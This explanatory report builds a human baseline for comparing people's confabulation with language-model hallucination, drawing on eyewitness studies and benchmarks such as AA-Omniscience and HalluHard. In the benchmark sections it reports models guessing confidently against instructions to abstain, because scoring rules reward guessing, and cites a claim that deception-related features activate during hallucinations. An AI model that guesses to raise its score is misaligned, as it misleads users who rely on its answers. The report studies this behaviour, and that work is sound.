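# Building a fair human baseline for judging language model confabulation rates

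## What confabulation means in people and in language models

Confabulation means making a false statement, without intending to deceive, and presenting it as memory or knowledge. The term comes from medicine, where it describes patients with damaged memories recounting events that never happened. Healthy people make milder errors of the same kind, as when a witness remembers a beard the robber did not have or a quiz player confidently names the wrong capital. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce fluent false statements, which AI researchers usually call hallucinations. Psychologists have measured human error rates for decades, and AI developers measure those of models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Comparing the two rates requires a human baseline, which is people's result on a test, used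 as the standard for judging a model's result on the same test.

### The dispute over who makes more things up

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told reporters at a briefing that "It really depends how you measure it", but that he suspected AI models probably hallucinate less than humans do, though "in more surprising ways". He was arguing that hallucination does not prevent AI from reaching human-level intelligence, since broadcasters, politicians and people in every profession make mistakes all the time. He acknowledged that the confidence with which models present false things as fact might be a problem. TechCrunch covered the briefing, and BusinessGhana reprinted that coverage as *AI models hallucinate less than humans*.

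The reprint contains no figures from Amodei for either models or people. According to the reprint, his claim is also hard to check because most hallucination benchmarks compare models with each other and don't test people.

Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 had outperformed humans on structured factual quizzes in internal tests, and that Amodei had cited such results at a technology fair in Paris. The story is dated 26 May, but the fair, VivaTech (2025), had announced that it would open on 11 June, so the story describes as past an event that was still two weeks away. It also does not name the quizzes, give any scores or describe the human participants. Nobody could build a baseline from this report, and it is safer to treat Amodei's remark as a suspicion, which is what he called it.

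In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects this defense of models, though he doesn't mention Amodei. He writes that people say false things for many reasons, including lying, misremembering, failing to think, and taking drugs. A model, he argues, produces true and false sentences by the same process, which reconstructs likely words for a given context and never checks them against the facts. Human error therefore doesn't excuse or fix the model's errors. His account fits a model that answers from memory alone better than one with a search tool, and the report in BusinessGhana lists web search among the techniques that seem to lower hallucination rates.

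Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a talk that confabulations "are exactly what people do". Gary Marcus replied in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* that people, some psychiatric disorders aside, rarely make things up wholesale. His example is ChatGPT's false claim that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. Marcus suspects that the model confused him with Gary Oswalt, an illustrator who had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He writes that he has never met a person who invented anything so outlandish, except as a joke.

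No baseline can settle the whole of this argument. Marcus is right that an error rate cannot establish that two respondents' errors have the same cause, because they can be wrong equally often for different reasons. But someone deciding whether a model may take over a job that people now do will want to know how often each gets it wrong, whatever the mechanism.

Marcus's "rarely" and Hinton's "all the time" are both claims about frequency, but neither man gives a number. The people Marcus has met are also a poor sample, because hardly anyone asks them thousands of questions about strangers, as users ask a chatbot every hour. Amodei and Marcus disagree less than they seem to, since both say that the model's errors are odder than people's. A baseline therefore has to record the kind of each false statement as well as the number, so that a date that is off by a year is not counted the same as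 an imaginary chicken.

### Confabulation, hallucination, false recall and lying

A witness sees a blue car drive away from an accident. If she tells the police it was red to protect the driver, she is lying. If she says it was red because she remembers it that way, that is false recall, which means reporting as remembered something that was not in the event. False recall is one kind of confabulation. A man who states that Sydney is the capital of Australia is also confabulating, though he need not be recalling any particular event.

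In psychiatry, "hallucination" means a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to using the word for language models, which have no senses and so cannot misperceive anything. They add that the term suggests a conscious experience, for which they see no evidence. They prefer "confabulation" because a confabulating patient reconstructs information wrongly under the influence of existing knowledge, expectation and context, and does not recognise the result as false. They think this fairly describes a program that generates text from learned patterns, though they concede that the word is less familiar and less vivid.

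Some AI researchers have also adopted the term "confabulation". *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, says the term has gained traction for fluent, plausible text with subtle mistakes. Its example is the statement that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration, which sounds plausible to a layperson but is wrong because respiration breaks glucose down. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 40% of researchers instead preferred "fabrication".

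The analogy between patients and language models fits their output better than the causes behind it. Clinical confabulation usually follows an injury or illness, whereas a model that confabulates is working as its developers built it. Patients also mostly confabulate about their own lives, and a model has no comparable life to misremember. Smith and colleagues extend the comparison to anatomy, likening a language model to the left half of the brain working without the right, and a human supervisor to the missing half, but they offer no measurements to support this metaphor. Kim and colleagues keep the term "confabulation" but say that models work through fundamentally different mechanisms and that only the pattern of false information is analogous.

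A confabulating patient does not know that the story is false, but it is less clear whether a language model has any awareness of its errors. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* describes these errors as guesses that the model in some sense registers as probably wrong. As evidence, it mentions that researchers who examine a model's internals during a hallucination find active features associated with deception. If this holds generally, it is doubtful that "without intent to deceive" applies to models. The post still does not call the errors lies, on the ground that the model has no better answer to hide.

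Nobody can tell from an answer sheet whether the person or program that filled it in meant to deceive, but the designer of a baseline can remove the reasons to lie. A volunteer who watches a film of a staged theft has no one to protect, and a quiz with no prize gives people little reason to bluff. The false statements that remain can then reasonably count as confabulations, for both people and models.

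"Confabulation" has also acquired narrower technical senses in AI research, and these conflict. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, identifies confabulation by answers that are arbitrary and contradict each other, as when a model asked repeatedly for the birth year of an obscure chemist answers 1871, then 1904, then 1888. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for a question that the model gets wrong under every rewording and every setting they try, without once expressing doubt. A model that always answered 1871, wrongly and without expressing doubt, would be confabulating by Kim and colleagues' definition but not by the first.

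If some rewording does bring out the right year, Kim and colleagues call the original error a semantic illusion, after a well-known effect in people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. So a wrong answer does not prove that a person or a model lacks the knowledge. But the paraphrase test does not work on people. Kim and colleagues find that their labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases, and a person who hears ten versions of the same question will remember the earlier ones and start to wonder what is going on. A comparison between people and models therefore has to use the broad sense of "confabulation" given at the start of this section.

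### What can come of a question, and under what conditions

Henri Becquerel, Pierre Curie and Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. If a respondent is asked who won it, a reply that names all three is correct, and "the Curies" is partly correct. "Wilhelm Röntgen" is wrong, since he won in 1901. "I don't know" is an abstention, meaning the respondent declines to answer.

Most scoring problems come from replies near the edges of these categories. "The Curies" leaves someone out but contains nothing false, while "The Curies and Röntgen" includes a false statement. Many marking schemes give both replies partial credit, but a study of confabulation has to distinguish them. Hedged replies, such as "I'm not sure, maybe Röntgen?", are also hard to classify. Kim and colleagues group them with abstentions because the hedge warns the reader that the answer may be wrong, but a scorer could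 equally count them as wrong answers with a warning. Either choice is defensible as long as the scorer applies it to both people and models.

AI research has often been careless about defining hallucination. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In the rest, a model that admits its ignorance could be counted the same as one that invents an answer. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own paper had done so.

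Abstention needs its own column because it can change a result completely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, mentions the extreme case of a model that always outputs "I don't know", which makes no errors but is useless. Smaller differences in willingness to answer can also decide who comes out ahead. If a person attempts 60 questions out of 100 and gets 12 wrong, while a model attempts all 100 and gets 18 wrong, the person has made fewer false statements, but the model has been right in a larger share of its attempts. Which of them confabulates less depends on whether the error rate is calculated over all questions or only those attempted, so Amodei's "how you measure it" is a serious qualification.

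There is reason to expect people and models to differ in their willingness to guess. The Astral Codex Ten post notes that a pupil who doesn't know who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico could always write "John Smith", with a tiny chance of being right and no marks lost for being wrong. Hardly anyone does this, because it would be embarrassing. According to the post, a model in early training is rewarded for a lucky guess and not penalized for a bad one, so it learns to guess every time, and developers then use later training to reduce the habit. The explanation is informal and the post has no data on how often people guess, but it suggests that part of any gap between people and models could come from people's embarrassment about guessing, and less of it from knowledge and memory than the scores imply.

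Four terms describe the conditions under which someone answers:

- Free report means that the respondent may leave a question unanswered. Example: "Who won the prize? Leave the line blank if you don't know."
- Forced report means that every question must get an answer. Example: "Write down a name, even if you have to guess."
- Closed-book means answering from memory alone, with no search, notes or tools. Example: the person has handed in her phone, and the model has no access to the web.
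- Ground truth is the record that decides whether an answer is right. Example: the film of the staged theft, or the official list of Nobel laureates.

A wrong answer on a forced-report test, which requires an answer to every question, may not fit the definition of confabulation. A person who writes "Röntgen" because the instructions demanded a name has not presented it as knowledge, and she would say so if asked. Her wrong answer is evidence of confabulation only if she could have marked it as a guess and did not. The same holds for a model whose instructions forbid it to abstain. Rates from forced tests and from tests that allow abstention therefore measure different things, even when the questions are identical.

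### Which false statements count

This report is about false statements of fact, such as what happened in a film, who won a prize, or whether a certain law exists. AI researchers often use "hallucination" more broadly, and Kim and colleagues list papers that apply it to faulty reasoning and to output that conflicts with the user's instructions. Those failures also matter, but this report excludes them because they are not false memories and the human studies that could supply a baseline did not count them.

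People also invent reasons for their own choices, and psychologists often call this confabulation as well. The classic source is a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of its studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had played any part. No record exists to check a shopper's explanation against. Only the group's choices show that position mattered, and no single explanation can be marked wrong, because that shopper might have picked the right-hand pair anyway. To study errors of this kind, a researcher has to vary a suspected cause, see whether choices shift, and compare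 the shift with the reasons people give. Such an experiment tests self-knowledge, so its results do not belong in the same rate as wrong answers to factual questions.

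## What hallucination benchmarks for language models count

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) mentions that models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family can have a hallucination rate of only about 1% on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics. On the paper's own, harder benchmark, GPT-5 had a rate of 72%. On AA-Omniscience, a set of expert questions, one version of GPT-5 had a rate of 81%. Much of this spread comes from the benchmarks, which set different tasks and divide the errors by different totals. Anyone comparing a human rate with a model's has to know which task and total produced the model's rate.

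### Expert questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience is the closest of these benchmarks to an ordinary quiz. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched the closed-book test in 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

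Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) produced the questions in *AA-Omniscience* with a program built on GPT-5. The program turns facts from authoritative publications into questions with one short answer each, then rewrites or discards any that are ambiguous or that only a reader of the source could follow. For example, it rewrote "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" to ask about a named operation in JavaScript, and it dropped a question about the date of the last change to a documentation page. The researchers want questions that only an expert could answer, so they also test them on models from many laboratories and use the results to keep the set hard. This filtering raises error rates, so the rates don't show how often a model errs on everyday questions.

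The instructions tell the model to give only the answer. If it does not know, or needs more context or tools, it should say so, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This makes it a free-report test, in which the model may decline to answer, although the instructions don't specify the penalty for a wrong answer.

A second language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The right answer to the coke question is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required precision, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted. At launch the grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had agreed better with human graders than the other models the company tried.

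Some of the grading rules are strict. If the correct answer is version 1.5.0, then "1.5" is incorrect. The rules for hedged replies are more lenient. One sample reply is an admission of not knowing who first proposed a thought experiment, followed by the suggestion that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the grader must mark the reply as not attempted.

### Three error rates from one set of answers

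Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The same answers then yield three different error rates:

- Errors per question asked means wrong answers divided by all questions: i/(c+p+i+a).
- Errors per answer given means wrong answers divided by all answers attempted: i/(c+p+i).
- Errors per question not answered correctly means wrong answers divided by wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions together: i/(p+i+a). Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate.

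Coverage, the share of questions that receive an answer instead of an abstention, is also useful. Artificial Analysis combines right and wrong answers in an index, 100(c−i)/(c+p+i+a), which it now calls the Net Score. A model scores 100 if it gets everything right, 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, and −100 if it gets everything wrong.

At launch, the version of GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate. Out of every 100 questions, it failed to answer 61 correctly, and about 49 of those 61 (81%) were wrong answers. The other 12 were partial answers or abstentions. GPT-5 therefore gave between 88 and 100 answers, depending on how many of the 12 were abstentions, and between 49% and 56% of its answers were wrong.

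The table gives the same conversion for other models. The v1.1 rows come from a revised question set, and their counts are calculated from each model's Net Score and either its accuracy or its hallucination rate. The column for answers given is calculated as if no answers were partial, except in the row for Claude Fable 5.1 on the original set.

| Model and question set | Correct per 100 asked | Wrong per 100 asked | Wrong per 100 answers given | Wrong per 100 not answered correctly |
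|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), original | 39 | 49 | 56 | 81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, original | 16 | 22 | 58 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original | 67 | 24 | 25 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 24 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a hallucination rate of 26%, less than a third of GPT-5's, because it declined most of the questions it could not answer. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. Reading "26%" as the share of Haiku's answers that were false would understate that share by about half.

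The rate can also rise when little else has changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had attempted 93.4% of the original questions and got 67.2% right, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. These figures imply that, out of 100 questions, the model gave about 67 correct answers, 24 wrong ones and 2 partial ones, and abstained on 7. The previous model, Claude Fable 5, had a hallucination rate of 63.6%. The rate rose nine points although Fable 5.1 gave fewer than two more wrong answers per 100 questions. It also gave nearly two more right answers, so the two models' index scores were level.

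In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some faulty ones. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the answers, and scores are not comparable with those from the original set.

On 1 November 2026, a different model led each measure on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best Net Score, 54. Compared with Carbon, Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers per 100 questions and about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (November 2026)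 reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, two new OpenAI models. Only the new Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy than Astra.

A model with a very low hallucination rate can also know very little. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The index has this problem too. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 at launch and ranked fourth out of 36.

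### Why scoring rules encourage guessing

Even with error-free training text, a model will have gaps in its knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows this with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but according to the paper, this often fails because developers aim for the wrong scores.

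Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns none. The same holds for any chance above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore one with the same knowledge that abstains when unsure. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers who train models to do well on such benchmarks therefore also train them to guess.

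The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. The model would read that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1−t) points. If its chance of being right is q, an answer earns on average q − (1−q)·t/(1−t), which is above zero only when q is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

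AA-Omniscience's index has a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-5 (high) gave about ten more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions at launch, and would have scored better by declining every question. It guessed often even though the instructions advised against it, as one would expect if training had made guessing a habit.

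That is still only indirect evidence. The arithmetic proves that guessing raises scores under the usual rules, but not how much of any particular model's guessing came from developers pursuing those scores. A proper test would train the same model under both scoring rules. The v1.1 results suggest that developers can reduce guessing a lot. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% and GPT-6.2 Astra to 59%. Artificial Analysis has also made the kind of change the paper recommends. Its overall Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it.

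People also respond to scoring rules. The paper notes that students bluff on written exams, and that some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers. If a quiz doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, each person decides how readily to guess.

### Questions about things that do not exist

An invented item is a question about a person, law, product or event that does not exist, so any substantive answer is false and the scorer doesn't have to look anything up. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) used a program to make 62,411 nonexistent terms and names by taking real ones apart and recombining the pieces. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and fragments of event names produced a "Delta Air train crash". The program then discarded anything it found in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A few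 real things remained, and a web search flagged 4.6% of the items in a sample as existing, but removing those did not change the findings.

Some of the prompts ask whether the thing exists. Others are questions with a false premise, such as where the Delta Air train crash took place. A language model judges whether each reply abstains, and the hallucination rate is the share of replies that do not. Jung and Gonen had four people label 120 replies, and the judge agreed with them at least as well as the people agreed with each other.

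The wording of the question made a large difference. Six small open models wrongly accepted an invented item 16% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Google model in the study (Google has since released Gemini 4), went from 6% to 42% on invented terms. Rates among the small models ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B.

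Models sometimes made things up even when they abstained. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 23 of them made specific claims about related matters. In 11 of the 64, or 17%, some of these claims were false or invented. When asked about the Delta Air train crash, Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented. It then described a Delta plane that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded in 2017. Jung and Gonen mark this description as a hallucination. Sixty-four replies are too few for a precise correction, but they show that the published rates miss some false statements. The scoring also counts a reply as an abstention if it declines to give a date for an invented event but treats the event as real.

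A model can do well on such a test by declining to answer anything, so the test needs real items too. Jung and Gonen added some and found that the models that abstained most on invented items, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones.

It is less clear how well invented items can stand in for obscure real ones. Jung and Gonen recommend them for this purpose because abstention rates on the two were strongly correlated (0.78) across 64 combinations of model, prompt and type of item. But two rates can be strongly correlated and still be far apart. In an experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more readily on made-up artworks and research papers than on obscure real ones. They suspect that the training text contains just enough about an obscure work to lead a model to guess. If so, a low confabulation rate on invented items could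 make a model look more reliable than it is on rare facts.

### Long conversations with checked citations

HalluHard, Fan and colleagues' benchmark, is closer to how people use chatbots for work. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. One legal question is whether a court should admit a witness's testimony about what a mechanic accused of assault had told him the night before. After each of the first two answers, another language model, playing the user, writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three rounds. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

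To score an answer outside programming, the researchers extract its individual claims with a language model and sample up to five of them. A judging program then searches the web for the cited source, opens the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. For example, one model wrote that a benchmark called SimpleQA contains time-sensitive questions, and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists, but it says that the answers should not change over time. For programming, the judge looks for nonexistent packages and functions, and one is enough to fail the whole answer.

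Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the best result in the February 2026 paper, with an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% when it answered from memory. Web search lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models.

HalluHard counts a true statement as a hallucination if the cited source does not contain it, so the 60% figure for Opus does not mean that 60% of what it wrote was false. Citing from memory is hard. On questions about research papers, Opus without search gave a faulty reference for 39% of its claims, and for 84% the source did not support the content. With search, these figures fell to 7% and 30%. A lawyer who had to footnote every sentence from memory would also fail often, even if the legal advice was sound. HalluHard's rate therefore mixes confabulation with bad citation,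 and the published averages do not separate them.

The judge makes mistakes too. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten answers. They agreed on 92.5% of the decisions about content, and the judge's decisions matched their joint verdict on 87.9%. The judge is accurate enough to tell a hallucination rate of 30% from one of 60%, but not to separate two models whose rates are a few points apart.

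Hallucination rates rose in later rounds for questions that need citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first round came up again. But in programming the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### Summaries and other work checked against a source

In a summary benchmark, the model is told to summarize a document using only its contents. A checking program then looks for statements that the document does not support. Rates on such tests can be very low. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that the lowest rates on the company Vectara's leaderboard in October 2025 were 0.6%, for AntGroup's Finix S1-32B, and 0.7%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both figures are more than a year old.

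The rates are low largely because the model does not have to remember anything. The fair human comparison would be people who write summaries with the document open, and their mistakes would mostly be slips of reading or copying. Fan and colleagues add that a test of this kind measures how well a model follows instructions. If a summary of an article about Marie Curie says that she won two Nobel Prizes, and the article never mentions this, the statement is unsupported but true.

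Newer tests of this kind use professional work. In Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, a model prepares legal documents for 120 tasks, and judges compare them with the case materials. A document that contains one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule is reasonable for a law firm, but it makes longer documents more likely to fail. If each statement has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, then 18% of documents with 20 statements will contain at least one unsupported statement, compared with 63% of documents with 100 statements.

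## How often witnesses report details that never happened

Eyewitness researchers can measure confabulation because they know exactly what the witness saw. They stage an event or show a film, interview the participants later, and compare each detail of their accounts with the record. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) followed this procedure with 90 people. Their one-minute film shows two robbers who walk past a row of shops, enter a corner shop, and run out with the shopkeeper chasing them. A week later, each participant met an interviewer in person, described the film in their own words, and then answered questions about it.

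### Coding an account detail by detail

Coders mark each detail in the transcript as correct, distorted or invented. If a robber in the film wears a brown jacket, then "a brown jacket" is correct and "a black jacket" is distorted. A getaway car would count as invented, since the robbers leave on foot. Dando and Adam call distorted details "errors" and keep "confabulations" for invented ones, but both are confabulations in the broad sense. Coders count a repeated detail only once.

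Coding requires judgment, so researchers usually have a second person recode some of the transcripts. In Dando and Adam's study, a coder who did not know the hypotheses recoded 30 transcripts. The two sets of counts agreed well, with a correlation of at least 0.84 for every category (1 would be perfect agreement).

The accuracy of an account is the share of its details that are correct:

accuracy = correct / (correct + distorted + invented)

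This formula excludes details that the witness leaves out. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give the example of a witness who names three of the five people present at an event. The account is 100% accurate but only 60% complete. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, accuracy falls to 75% and completeness stays at 60%.

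Subtracting accuracy from 100% gives errors per answer given, one of the three error rates for benchmarks. The rate of errors per question asked has no direct equivalent in a free account, because the witness decides which details to mention. The closest substitute for a set of questions is a checklist of everything a witness could have reported. Dando and Adam's checklist for the robbery film has 111 items, and they calculate completeness as the share of these that a participant recalled correctly.

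### How accurate people are about events they saw

Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, tested memory for real experiences. Some participants had taken an audio-guided art tour designed for the study, and others were hospital employees who had gone through a mandatory fitting for a respiratory mask. Both events followed a set course, so the researchers could check what people said about them. According to Diamond's summary in TheScienceBreaker, *How accurate is our memory?*, people described the events between two days and two years later, and 93–95% of the checkable details were accurate. Older people and those with longer delays remembered less, but what they reported was no less accurate.

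Experts had expected much lower accuracy. Neuroskeptic (2020) writes in *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory* that the researchers described their methods to 68 psychologists who specialize in memory, whose median prediction was 40% accuracy. Witnesses may also underestimate their own accuracy. Paulo, Albuquerque and colleagues (2015) interviewed people 48 hours after they watched a film of a mock robbery and found that they overestimated their own error rate.

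The people in Diamond and colleagues' study were highly accurate, but even at best they recalled only about a quarter of their experience, the Association for Psychological Science reports. Counting details one by one can also miss mistakes in their order. A witness who gets every detail right but puts the chase before the robbery could still have a perfect score. In a related study by Diamond and Levine, older adults were less likely than younger ones to remember the true order of events, according to Baycrest, a Toronto research hospital.

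The errors were spread unevenly among people. There were 74 participants, and those who took the art tour recalled more than 50 details each on average. If each of 50 details had a 6% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, only about 5% of people would make no errors, but 24% made none. Part of the gap arises because some people reported fewer checkable details, but some people are probably also more error-prone than others. A baseline built on only a dozen people could therefore be badly off, even if it included thousands of details.

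Accuracy in interview experiments is usually somewhat lower. Many of them test the cognitive interview, in which the interviewer asks the witness to return mentally to the scene and report everything, however trivial it seems. A meta-analysis of 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees found an accuracy of 85% for cognitive interviews and 82% for standard ones. The cognitive interview produced many more correct details and slightly more incorrect ones. *The cognitive interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010), a review of 25 years of research, also found both increases.

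The number of false details per witness is a poor measure of how prone someone is to confabulate, because it rises when people talk more. Odinot, Memon and colleagues interviewed witnesses twice with the cognitive interview. The second interview contained more errors than the first, but the share of details that were correct did not change. When the researchers pooled the unique details from both interviews, accuracy was slightly lower than in the first interview alone.

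### Distorted details and invented ones

Most of these studies give little information about how many false details are pure inventions, but Dando and Adam counted inventions separately. They mainly tested whether giving a brief account straight after the event helps witnesses. A third of the participants gave one to ChatCharlie, a chatbot that asks a fixed series of questions, another third gave one to a person, and the rest gave none. The table shows the average results of the full interview a week later.

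| Account given just after the film | Correct details | Distorted details | Invented details | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the chatbot | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 89% | 51% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 90% | 47% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85% | 34% |

Across the three groups, witnesses distorted about 10% of details and invented about 2%, or roughly one invented detail per interview. This somewhat supports Gary Marcus's view that people rarely make things up wholesale, at least when they describe something they have just seen. The human baseline depends heavily on the definition of confabulation, since it would be 2% if only inventions counted and 12% if every false detail did.

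Dando and Adam write that both groups who gave an early account invented fewer details than the group who gave none. But in their reported averages, the group with no early account invented the fewest details, and the group who had spoken to a person invented the most. The reported significance tests fit the averages if the labels in the text are in the wrong order. This discrepancy puts the claim that early accounts reduce invention in doubt, but it does not affect the overall figure of about one invented detail per interview.

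Forgetting over the week cannot explain most of the false details. Accounts given within ten minutes of the film already contained errors, as the averages imply they were 87% accurate when given to a person and 89% accurate when given to the chatbot. Participants who made these early mistakes had apparently misperceived the film or filled a gap almost at once.

Direct questions seem to have lowered accuracy. The three groups' accuracy ranged from 86% to 93% when participants described the film in their own words, and from 71% to 84% when they answered questions. People presumably mention what they remember best first, so the questions test weaker memories. Dando and Adam also suggest that people feel pressure to give an interviewer an answer. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that accuracy was stable across the phases of their interviews. Such a drop matters for a comparison with language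 models because benchmarks consist almost entirely of direct questions.

### What people gain and lose by withholding answers

People can keep their answers accurate if they are allowed to leave out whatever they doubt. Koriat and Goldsmith measured this with 71 students at the University of Haifa and 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Although the questions were not about a witnessed event, the researchers wanted to explain how people in general, including witnesses, decide what to report.

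The students first took the test under forced report, guessing where necessary, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They then took the same test under free report, where they could skip questions without penalty. One group gained one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, on a random sample of 15 questions. The other group gained one shekel for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one.

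The table shows the results for students who had to write their own answers. The numbers of wrong and skipped questions are calculated from the group averages, so they are approximate.

| Condition | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions | Skipped per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced report | 47 | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| Free report, lose 1 for a wrong answer | 38 | 12 | 50 | 24 |
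| Free report, lose 10 for a wrong answer | 39 | 5 | 56 | 12 |

The option to skip removed more than three quarters of the wrong answers, but also about nine right ones per 100 questions. The pattern was similar with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 64% under forced report to 84% with the small penalty and 91% with the large one, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 64% to 47% and 44%.

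The students who faced the larger penalty had also done better on the forced test, which may be why the table shows higher accuracy for them with no loss of correct answers. After Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this difference and combined the two kinds of question, students with the large penalty had higher accuracy (89% against 81%) but got fewer of all the questions right (39% against 45%). In an earlier experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith had offered a bonus for every right answer and taken away all the winnings for a single wrong one. A quarter of the participants under this rule made no errors.

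Koriat and Goldsmith explain these results with a simple model. A person thinks of the best available answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that likelihood passes a threshold, which rises with the penalty. A student who wants to win as much as possible should answer when more than 50% sure if a mistake costs one shekel, and when more than 91% sure if it costs ten. The same arithmetic applies to penalties on AI benchmarks. In practice the threshold was probably less clear-cut, because the researchers had promised that nobody would have to pay for losses, so a student who was already far behind had little to lose by guessing.

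Withholding answers improves accuracy only if people can tell which ones are doubtful. In Koriat and Goldsmith's simulations, when confidence had no relation to correctness, raising the confidence threshold for answering left accuracy unchanged and reduced the number of right answers. When confidence separated right from wrong perfectly, people could reach 100% accuracy without losing any right answers. The students were between these extremes but closer to the second. For written answers, the correlation between confidence and correctness averaged 0.87, and their average confidence (50%) was close to the share they got right (47%).

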